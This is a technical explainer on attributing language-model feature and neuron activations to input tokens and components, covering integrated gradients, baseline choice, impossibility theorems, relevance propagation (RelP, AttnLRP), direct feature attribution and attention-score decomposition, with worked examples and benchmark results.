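A gradient at a single point is misleading when the slope changes between the old input and the new one. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path between them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to explain networks' outputs, but it can also explain a feature's activation $f$.

The method needs a baseline embedding $e'_i$ for every position. All positions then move together, in a straight line, from the baseline to the actual text:

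$$e_i(\alpha) = e'_i + \alpha\,(e_i - e'_i), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Each position's score is the average gradient along this path, multiplied by the distance its embedding has moved:

$$A_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\bigg|_{e(\alpha)} d\alpha.$$

Unlike gradient × input, these scores add up to a known total, the feature's activation minus its activation at the baseline. This property is completeness, and the proof is short. By the chain rule, the activation changes along the path at the rate

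$$\frac{df}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $f(e) - f(e')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The result doesn't depend on the model being linear, so it still holds when the attention weights change along the path.

Completeness requires $f$ to be reasonably smooth. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, state that it holds if $f$ is continuously differentiable, or if $f$ has a bounded rate of change and a gradient at almost every point of every straight path. They add that the more general completeness claim in the original integrated gradients paper is false. The kink in a ReLU feature rarely causes trouble, but JumpReLU and TopK features have jumps, so their attribution scores can add up to less than the total change in activation.

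### The three-token example with a zero baseline

In the three-token example, the feature had a bias of −0.5 and an activation of 0.4, and gradient × input gave scores of 1.2, −0.3 and 0. With a zero vector as the baseline at every position and attention fixed as before, the residual stream at point $\alpha$ on the path is $\alpha\,(2.3, 1.4)$, so the pre-activation is $0.9\alpha - 0.5$. This is negative until $\alpha = 5/9$, so the ReLU blocks the gradient up to that point. Over the remaining 4/9 of the path, the gradient is the same as at the actual input. The integrated gradients scores are therefore 4/9 of the gradient × input scores, or 0.533, −0.133 and 0. They add up to 0.4, the feature's activation.

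Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points. With ten points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the gate is open at five, which gives scores of 0.6, −0.15 and 0. These sum to 0.45 instead of 0.4. A hundred points give a sum of 0.405. Comparing the sum with the true difference in activation checks for this numerical error and takes only two forward passes.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so the individual scores can be wrong even when the check passes. Removing token 1 lowers the activation by 0.4, not the 0.533 its score suggests, and removing token 2 raises it by 0.3, not 0.133.

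Using the pre-activation as the target avoids the problem caused by the jump in a JumpReLU feature. In this example, the scores are again 1.2, −0.3 and 0. They sum to 0.9, the difference between the pre-activation on the text (0.4) and at the baseline (−0.5).

### Flat regions

If the bias is −1, the pre-activation is $0.9\alpha - 1$, which is negative along the whole path, so every score is 0. Completeness holds because the feature is off at both ends. But token 2 is keeping the feature off, since without it the activation would be 0.2. Integrated gradients misses this because the path scales all three tokens together and never reaches an input where token 1 is present and token 2 is absent.

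With a different baseline, where only token 2 is zero, the activation falls from 0.2 to 0 along the path and token 2 gets a score of −0.2. This must equal the measured effect, because token 2 is the only token that changes and so receives the whole difference. But two forward passes give the same number, so integrated gradients is useful only when several tokens differ from the baseline and the change in activation has to be divided among them.

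Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also start from the problem of flat regions. The target they attribute is the log-probability of the next token. Their example is the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU. When $z$ is very negative, the slope is almost zero, yet a large enough increase in $z$ still has a large effect on the output. They conclude that attribution should include curvature.

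Adding a curvature term barely helps in their own softplus example. At $z = -10$, the slope and curvature of softplus are both about 0.000045. If $z$ rises to 2, the function rises by 2.13, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.0005 and the curvature term adds only 0.003. Integrated gradients with a baseline at $z = 2$ would recover the full difference, because its path crosses the bend.

HETA's score for token $i$ has three ingredients:

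$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-weighted information that reaches the target position, $S_i$ measures curvature, and $I_i$ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked. Because $I_i$ comes from a direct intervention, it works in flat regions where both derivatives vanish. But it requires a forward pass for every token, which loses the main advantage of gradients. None of these quantities is negative, so the score can't show whether a token raises or lowers the target.

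In the published tests, HETA did much better than integrated gradients. One test joined a story excerpt to a passage that answers a science question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science passage. For the language model GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and integrated gradients scored −0.34. The scale is unclear, because the paper normalizes each method's scores to sum to 1, so a method with no negative scores could not exceed 1 on this test. Other tests perturbed the input according to the scores and measured the change in the output, which favours a method like HETA that already measures the effect of masking each token. Pramanik and colleagues did not test hidden features.

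### What the baseline means

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a feature's activation at the input and its activation at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes which difference is explained. The table shows this for the three-token feature with its original bias of −0.5.

| Baseline | Activation there | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0 | 0.533 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.4 |
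| Average of the three embeddings, at every position | 0.167 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.367 | 0.233 |
| Actual text, with token 1 replaced by a copy of token 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Token 3 contributes nothing compared with a zero vector, but it suppresses the feature compared with an average embedding. Both scores are correct.

Many implementations use zero vectors as the baseline to represent an absence of input, but no token has a zero embedding, so the model never learned to treat that vector as "no word here". Normalization can also make the integral harder to approximate. In a transformer that adds no position vectors to its embeddings, multiplying every embedding by $\alpha$ barely changes the first attention layer's normalized input until $\alpha$ is small enough for the constant that prevents division by zero to matter. Much of the change from text to no text can therefore happen in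 a short stretch near zero, which ten evenly spaced points may miss.

A mask token makes more sense as a baseline for models such as BERT, which learned during training that it stands for a hidden word. Most models that generate text were trained without one. People sometimes fill the baseline with end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens instead, but in training these usually marked the boundary between documents. A baseline of EOS tokens therefore carries information, and a feature that detects document boundaries might fire on it.

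With a counterfactual baseline, such as the same question about Oakland instead of Dallas, the scores explain why the feature responds differently to the two texts. The two texts must have the same number of tokens, and every token they share gets a score of exactly 0, however much the feature depends on it. A feature that fires on any question about a city would be equally active on both, so the scores would add up to 0.

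Using the same BOS token in the text and the baseline also solves the problem of its large scores, because its score is then 0. If an unusual word draws attention away from BOS, the resulting change in activation is attributed to the words that differ from the baseline, because the gradient passes through the attention weights as well as the content.

Using an average embedding as the baseline compares each word with a typical one, although the average is not a word. Another option is to compute scores against many real baseline texts and average them. The averaged scores add up to the activation minus its mean over those texts. Sarpong and Commey also mention baselines made for particular kinds of data, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. The activation at the baseline is worth reporting along with the scores, because readers need it to know what the total represents.

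#### Points between real inputs

Even when both ends of the path are real texts, the points between them are not. The midpoint between the embeddings of "Dallas" and "Oakland", for example, belongs to no token and never appeared in training. The feature may behave oddly at such points, and their gradients count as much as any others. If the feature switches on briefly in the middle of the path and off again, its rise and fall cancel in the total but may not cancel within each token's score. One token could then get a large positive score and another an equally large negative one because of inputs that can't occur.

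Sarpong and Commey list curved alternatives to the straight path, including paths that adapt to the model, paths through progressively less blurred images, and paths defined by a generative model. All of them satisfy completeness, because the proof holds for any smooth path, but they divide the total differently among the input features.

### Interpolating inputs or activations

Integrated gradients can score neurons or earlier features instead of tokens, using either of two paths. One interpolates the embeddings and lets every activation change with them, which covers all components in one set of passes. The other interpolates one component's activation and holds the rest of that layer at its actual values. This gives the exact effect of replacing that component, but each component needs its own set of passes.

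With interpolated embeddings, an internal activation $h$ usually doesn't change at a steady rate. The chain rule accounts for this by weighting the gradient at each point by how much $h$ changes there:

$$\text{Cond}_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial t}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $t$ is the target. This is the component's conductance, the part of the integrated gradients total that passes through it. According to Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, a common implementation instead multiplies the total change in $h$ by the average gradient, which is mathematically incorrect.

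The shortcut's error can be large. Suppose a logit equals $h^2$, where $h$ is the three-token feature's activation. The logit is 0.16 on the text and 0 at the zero baseline, and conductance gives the feature the full 0.16. The shortcut multiplies the change in activation, 0.4, by the average of $2h$ along the path, 0.178, and gets 0.071. This is too low because the shortcut weights the first 5/9 of the path as much as the rest, although the feature is off there and its activation doesn't change. The two versions may differ less in practice. On a benchmark of 12 model-task combinations, they scored almost the same on average.

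### How many steps it takes

That benchmark tests whether an attribution method can find the components a model needs for a task. It uses pairs of prompts with different answers. The method ranks the model's attention heads and MLP blocks. The test then keeps the highest-ranked components at their values from the original prompt and replaces the rest with values from the other prompt. Faithfulness is the resulting difference between the two answers' logits, scaled so that 0 means every component has been replaced and 1 is the intact model. The main metric, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1 to 100 percent.

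Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others. The area also depends mostly on large sets of components, since half of it comes from keeping between 50 and 100 percent of them, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore added a second metric, compactness, which counts how often the original answer still beats the other one and gives much more weight to small sets.

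| Method | Backward passes per pair of prompts | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 5 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |

Increasing the number of steps from five to ten made a large difference, but increasing it further to thirty made none. Some complete failures are not visible in the average score. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the name-prediction task, five steps scored 0.25, no better than random, while ten scored 1.37. Gradient × input also scored 0.25 for this model and task. A bad gradient at the original prompt may be part of the explanation, since that gradient makes up a fifth of the five-step average but only a tenth of the ten-step average.

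Expected gradients matched thirty-step integrated gradients with one backward pass per pair. It uses one random point on each path instead of evenly spaced points, and relies on averaging over many pairs. The original version also drew its baselines at random from the data, whereas Arora and colleagues used the second prompt of each pair as the baseline.

This saving mostly disappears when the aim is to explain one activation on one text. In the three-token example, a single draw gives scores of 1.2, −0.3 and 0 if the random point falls in the open part of the path, which happens with probability 4/9, and three zeros otherwise. The average over many draws is correct, but each draw needs its own backward pass.

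The advantage over gradient × input was less consistent for smaller components. Arora and colleagues ranked individual neurons at each token on eight tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. The average CPR was 1.49 for gradient × input and 1.47 for integrated gradients with ten steps. Integrated gradients scored higher on compactness, 0.60 to 0.48, but about three quarters of that gap came from the four arithmetic tasks. So the extra steps helped find small sets of important neurons but made little difference for large sets.

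The paper's own method, Matryoshka attribution, beat all of these on CPR, with 2.06 on the first benchmark. It learns one score per component by gradient descent. Each training step chooses a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. In the version with plain gradient descent, the first step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path. Later steps improve on this because the model then runs with the less important components partly replaced, as it will in the test.

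All of these scores explain a difference between two logits, and the benchmark evaluates sets of components over many prompts. Nobody has published a similar comparison for scores that divide one feature's activation among input tokens.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, scores from complete and linear methods are no better than guessing for working out how a model responds to changes in an input. Both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over different sets of other inputs, are complete and linear. The argument has five premises:

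1. Someone wants to know how the target changes when one input $x_j$ moves within some distance $\delta$ of its actual value, for example whether the target rises or falls. The only evidence is the attribution scores.
2. The scores are complete.
3. The method is linear. Here this means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
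4. The baseline, or at least part of it if there are several, lies outside the range of values in question.
5. The set of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour within that range, joined to straight-line segments outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

The second and third premises imply that, in a model that is a sum of separate functions, the score of $x_j$ is $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$. Because the score depends only on these two values, someone constructing a counterexample can choose any behaviour for $f_j$ near $x_j$, then change $f_j$ farther away so that its value at the baseline gives any score they want.

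Two functions of a single input show this. Let $f(x) = |2x - 1|$ and $g(x) = 2 - |2x - 1|$, and let the actual input be 1 and the baseline 0. Both functions equal 1 at both points, so every complete method gives the input a score of 0 for each function. Yet at the actual input, $f$ has a slope of 2 and $g$ has a slope of −2, so no rule that uses only the score can distinguish them. In general, the rates at which such a rule correctly identifies each of the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin flip.

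The plain gradient does tell $f$ and $g$ apart. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it correctly detects sensitivity to an input if the changes are small enough, but it can fail for larger changes.

A worst case over all possible models is weak evidence of how often the scores mislead in practice, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of random polynomials, the score and the slope had opposite signs 25 to 50 percent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested how well each method could predict whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients were sometimes much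 better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one that set each input to its minimum.

The theorem is about what an attribution method can't reveal if it satisfies both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it as showing that desirable properties of attribution can't coexist. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, says that the theorem proves completeness and linearity incompatible.

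Retraining can produce equally good models that rely on two strongly correlated inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues also prove that a ranking of the inputs then cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across them, unless it declares a tie. This matters for claims about a kind of model in general, but not for tracing a feature in one model with fixed weights.

Arora and colleagues note that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, because only the order of its scores matters and their sum is arbitrary. But this doesn't guarantee that the method is accurate. Arora and colleagues' better argument is that the method directly optimizes the result someone wants, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

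#### Applying the theorem to a feature

The proof can also apply to a feature's activation, since that is a function of the embeddings, as a model's final output is. Its premise about rich models is plausible for a feature deep in a transformer, although the experiments didn't include hidden units. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that strengthening a token's embedding would raise the activation, or a score of 0 that the token has no effect on the activation.

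But the theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, while with text we often want to know the effect of replacing a word with the baseline itself. Integrated gradients gives that effect exactly for the models in the proof, because they are sums of separate functions. Its errors here come from interactions between tokens. For example, a shared threshold led it to give token 1 a score of 0.533, although removing that token lowers the activation by only 0.4.

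The theorem also assumes that the scores are the only evidence, but a researcher with the model's weights can run the model on other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, with enough runs, a researcher can determine whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example with ten inputs, the test needs about 20,000 runs to reach over 90 percent sensitivity, because it has to search a continuous range of values. Checking how a feature responds to one particular replacement word takes only one forward pass.

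## Freezing the nonlinearities: relevance propagation and direct feature attribution

Integrated gradients makes its scores add up by averaging gradients over many inputs. Relevance propagation simplifies the model instead, so it needs only a single backward pass.

The three-token example was easy to attribute because we held the attention weights fixed, which made everything below the feature's ReLU linear. We can do the same in a real transformer. We run it normally and record the attention weights, the factors that the normalization layers divide by, and the fraction of its input that each activation function lets through. We then treat these numbers as constants in the backward pass, which changes the gradients but not the unit's activation.

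### The rules

The approach comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers. LRP starts with the target's value, called its relevance, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. A component with activation $a_i$ receives relevance $a_i \rho_i$, where the propagation coefficient $\rho_i$ plays the part of a gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put these coefficients into attribution patching, so that the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

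$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \rho.$$

This is relevance patching, or RelP. Arora and colleagues use the same coefficients in ADAG to divide a neuron's activation among the input tokens.

The table gives the rules for a model such as Llama 3.1. The label "const" marks a number that the backward pass treats as constant, $r$ is the root mean square of a vector's coordinates (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $g$ and $u$ are the gate and value that a gated neuron multiplies.

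| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm (normalization) | $x_i / r$ | $x_i / \text{const}(r)$ |
| SiLU (activation function) | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $x \cdot \text{const}(\sigma(x))$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | $\sum_k \text{const}(A_{qk})\, v_k$ |
| Product of gate and value | $g\,u$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{const}(g\,u)$ |

Linear layers need no special rule, although LRP has optional variants that reduce noise or emphasize positive contributions. State-space models, which have no attention weights to freeze, need their own rules.

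RMSNorm shows why freezing helps. It divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, so the first coordinate becomes 0.85. For that output, ordinary gradient × input gives the two coordinates scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which must cancel because doubling the whole vector would leave the output unchanged. With the divisor frozen, the first coordinate gets 0.85 and the second gets 0.

For SiLU, an input of 2 gives an output of 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so gradient × input gives 2.18, more than the output. The frozen slope is 0.88, which gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. This is how much the output would drop if the input went to zero, because the frozen slope is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point.

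The half rule for products corrects the double-counting in gated neurons. For factors of 2 and 3, it gives each factor a score of 3, while gradient × input gives each a score of 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as the half rule because its path scales both factors together. Setting either factor to zero would lower the product by 6, so the scores of 3 don't measure the effect of removing a factor.

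### Why the scores add up

With the attention weights and divisors frozen, attention and normalization are linear. For a linear function without a bias, the inputs multiplied by their gradients add up to the output. The gated MLP still contains a product after its SiLU is frozen, so doubling its input quadruples its output. Euler's theorem covers functions like this. If $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$, then

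$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x).$$

Here $k = 2$, and the half rule removes the extra factor. Arora and colleagues give this proof in their study of neuron circuits. Without the half rule, credit would double at every gated MLP, so a path through three of them would get eight times the credit it should.

Each operation now passes back exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the token scores at the embeddings add up to the unit's activation minus any relevance assigned to biases, as in the three-token example. Llama 3.1 has no biases in its attention or MLP layers, but GPT-2 and Pythia do, and most SAE encoders also have biases.

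As with integrated gradients, a correct total doesn't guarantee that each score predicts the effect of an intervention. A nearly closed gate also stays nearly closed when it is frozen, even if the input changes enough to open it. For the earlier GELU neuron whose input rose from −3 to 1, the frozen gate lets through about 0.1 percent of the input, so the predicted rise is about 0.005 instead of the actual 0.85. Frozen scores describe how the model computed an activation on this input, and they may not predict well what it would compute on another.

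### Direct feature attribution

If an SAE reads the output of an attention layer, freezing the attention pattern alone is enough to divide a feature's pre-activation among positions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this kind. Their SAEs read the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector. Each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the pre-activation at position $p$ is

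$$z = b + \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{pk}\,\big(w_h \cdot v^h_k\big),$$

where $w_h$ is the part of the encoder row that reads head $h$, $v^h_k$ is that head's value vector at position $k$, and $b$ collects the bias terms. Adding up the terms for each $k$ gives a score for each source position, and adding up the terms for each $h$ gives a score for each head. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution.

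The calculation is exact and needs no backward pass. In the three-token example, the encoder row's dot products with the three embeddings are 2, −1 and 0. Multiplying them by the attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 1.2, −0.3 and 0, which match the gradient scores.

Splitting by feature is useful because a whole head usually has several roles. Kissane and colleagues inspected the features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads have multiple unrelated roles.

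#### The "board" feature

One of the main examples is a feature in the second layer of GELU-2L that promotes "board" as the next token. It fires on a token when an earlier occurrence of that token was followed by "board". In a passage containing "blackboard" and then "shared black", it fires on the second "black".

Models do this through induction. An attention head attends from the repeated token to the token that followed it last time, and copies that token's content forward. The feature's top-activating examples highlight only the repeated token, which can be almost any token. Direct feature attribution scores the source positions instead, so it can credit the earlier "board" for the content the head copied from it.

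Kissane and colleagues also checked the feature's meaning without attribution. They wrote a simple rule that detects the pattern and compared it with the feature's activations. The strong activations matched the rule closely, though some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule matched but the feature did not activate. They inspected all 68 and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token.

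#### Going further back

Direct feature attribution stops at the attention layer's input. In the second layer, the vector at "board" already contains information that the first layer moved there from "black".

To trace an activation back through earlier layers, Kissane and colleagues also freeze the normalization factors and repeat the split in those layers. Their tool for GPT-2 Small follows only connections between attention layers, because the MLPs in between are not linear. RelP traces through an MLP by freezing its gates. Another option is to replace the MLP with a transcoder. According to *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, transcoders and attention with fixed weights form a strictly linear graph on any given input.

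RelP needs no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, but its coefficients for an MLP apply to only one input. The weights connecting one transcoder feature to another stay the same on every input, although the transcoder's reconstruction is imperfect.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Frozen attention lets us trace what a head moved, but not why it attended to that position. In the "blackboard" passage, the first "black" is essential because the head attends to "board" based on the fact that it follows "black". But this "black" influences where the head attends, not what it copies, so it receives no attribution for this effect.

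If we delete token 1 in the three-token example and the softmax shares its weight among the remaining tokens, the weights on tokens 2 and 3 rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The residual stream becomes (1.25, 2.0), and the pre-activation falls from 0.4 to −1.25, a drop of 1.65. Token 1's frozen score is only 1.2 because it leaves out the extra attention to token 2, which suppresses the feature and accounts for the other 0.45.

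Anthropic's attribution graphs have the same gap because they also hold attention constant. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, because the main step in the computation was choosing where to attend.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The original graph had a direct edge from the token "B" to the answer "B". That edge is accurate but doesn't show how the model chose B over A or C. Input attribution for a hidden unit would have the same problem. If a unit at the end of the prompt fired whenever the answer was B, attribution with frozen attention might assign most of the credit to the letter and little to the question, even though a different question would have led to a different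 letter.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues address this by attributing the attention score itself, before the softmax. The score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is a product of their two residual stream vectors, with a weight matrix $W_{QK}$ in between. Writing each vector as a sum of SAE features gives

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \dots,$$

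where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and decoder column of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $d_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. The remaining terms involve biases and reconstruction errors. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. All the terms together add up to the score exactly, although some ways of encoding position change the matrix depending on where the tokens are.

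A large model has too many heads to inspect them all, so Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and only connecting adjacent layers. The head's contribution, or head loading, is

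$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(d_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s},$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features at positions $p_s$ and $p_t$, and $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices through which the head reads and writes content. This formula uses the target's decoder column instead of its encoder row. It therefore measures how much the head writes in the direction that the feature represents, and unlike direct feature attribution, it doesn't divide up the feature's pre-activation. The switch from transcoders to residual stream SAEs also means that edges through MLPs are no longer linear.

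#### What they found

Another prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to names in general, and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", which changed only the input that determines where these heads attend. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead.

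They had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it instead. Scores computed with frozen attention patterns can't capture this compensation.

When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "petit" in French, features for the idea of an opposite helped direct attention at the position where the model answers. Suppressing those features made the model produce words such as "peu" and "faible", which are closer to synonyms. In the multiple-choice example, attention heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features. They weakened those features on option B and added them to A or C, and concluded that the model uses them to choose.

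The method still doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to "Sally" because its score there is high or because its scores elsewhere are low. The decomposition includes negative terms at other positions, but a researcher has to look for the important ones by hand. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also study why heads attend where they do. They look for low-dimensional signals that tokens carry from one component to another.

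For a single unit, one could combine the two kinds of attribution. Direct feature attribution would find the positions and heads that supplied the activation, and the pairs of features would help explain why those heads attended there. The published examples explain the model's answers. Nobody has tested this combination on a large set of units.

### How well frozen gradients match interventions

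Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and ordinary attribution patching with activation patching, using 100 pairs of prompts from the name-prediction task and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The attribution target was the difference between two output logits. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

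These figures show that RelP's estimates correlate with the true effects, but the estimates could still be too large or too small. Part of the improvement may come from using slopes like the one in the SiLU example, which approximate the effects of large changes better than the slope at a single point does.

#### Neuron circuits in Llama

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. Keeping the 200 or so highest-ranked neurons and setting the rest to their average activations preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. RelP used one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten and needed more neurons for the same result.

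The advantage was smaller for sparse features. RelP did slightly better than integrated gradients for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and no better for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found the two methods about equally faithful for SAE features on a similar task in Pythia-70M. So far, the main benefit of RelP for sparse features is that it takes less compute.

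RelP was also no better on average than ordinary attribution patching at finding connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. On a benchmark of five tasks with Llama 3.1, both methods had an average error of 0.08. Integrated gradients had an average error of 0.10 when it interpolated inputs and 0.16 when it interpolated activations.

Arora and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to the question of what drives a unit, because it attributes neurons' activations to earlier neurons. They scored connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed the weakest. Keeping about 100,000 connections preserved over 80 percent of the model's preference. RelP worked best when it blocked the gradient at the MLPs in between, so each score covered only the direct effect of one neuron on another. It also did better than integrated gradients. The test gives only indirect evidence that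 the scores identify what activates a neuron, because they weighted each connection by the later neuron's effect on the output and also measured success by the output.

They also traced questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, RelP found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Strengthening or weakening the groups changed the model's top answer in five of six cases. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

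#### Agreement with integrated gradients

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to study how Pythia-1b matches verbs to subjects such as "the key to the cabinet". RelP and eight-step integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. RelP took about 40 seconds per token position on one GPU, compared with about two minutes for integrated gradients.

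The agreement suggests that freezing did not distort the top of the ranking, although both methods could share an error. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the scores with interventions. They started from RelP's candidates, added a few neurons found another way, and removed those that made little difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting these to their averages removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing their activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83 percent of the way to that sentence's. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings.

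The lower part of the ranking depended more on the details of the method. Yao and colleagues blocked the gradient at all other MLPs when they scored a neuron. Removing this block left 42 of the top 50 neurons unchanged, but only 356 of the top 1,024. A researcher can probably ignore this choice when looking for a few important neurons, but not when trying to give a full account of an activation.

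#### Scoring input tokens with AttnLRP

Most of these tests score components inside the model. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead scored the tokens in the prompt. They mainly used AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP that also passes relevance back through the softmax instead of freezing attention, so a token can get credit for influencing where a head attends. They attributed the difference between the logit of a wrong token the model had chosen and the logit of a better alternative.

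One study took 60 failures from tests of instruction following, coding, mathematics and agentic tasks. For each failure, it masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model stopped choosing the wrong token.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures where the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, with frozen attention | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

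One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The plain gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of LRP emphasized the instruction not to use commas.

The small gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP suggests that freezing attention did little harm on this test. The larger gap between CP-LRP and the plain gradient is harder to interpret. The plain gradient measures sensitivity and isn't multiplied by the input, so some of the gap may come from CP-LRP's multiplication by the input rather than from the freezing. The test also counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, whether or not the new choice is correct.

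Tan and colleagues traced relevance through every layer, but many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then chose the wrong next digit. Their graphs gave each position a single score per layer, and they think explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

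## Attribution from model outputs alone

Gradients, frozen nonlinearities and activation patching all require access to a model's internals, which many users of commercial language models don't have. But these users can change the prompt and look at the response, and some attribution methods need nothing more.

Discussions of these methods often conflate two procedures. Both change the input and rerun the model, but one measures a hidden unit's activation and the other measures only the output. Measuring a hidden unit's activation requires access to the model's internals, but not gradients.

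*N2G* (2023) describes a procedure that reads the activation of a hidden neuron. It takes a passage where the neuron fires on a token, cuts away the text before that token, and measures how much the activation there changes. A later version, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), also measures the importance of each token and replaces the important ones with likely substitutes from a small language model. For one neuron, this produced a graph of the words that make the neuron fire when they come before "except".

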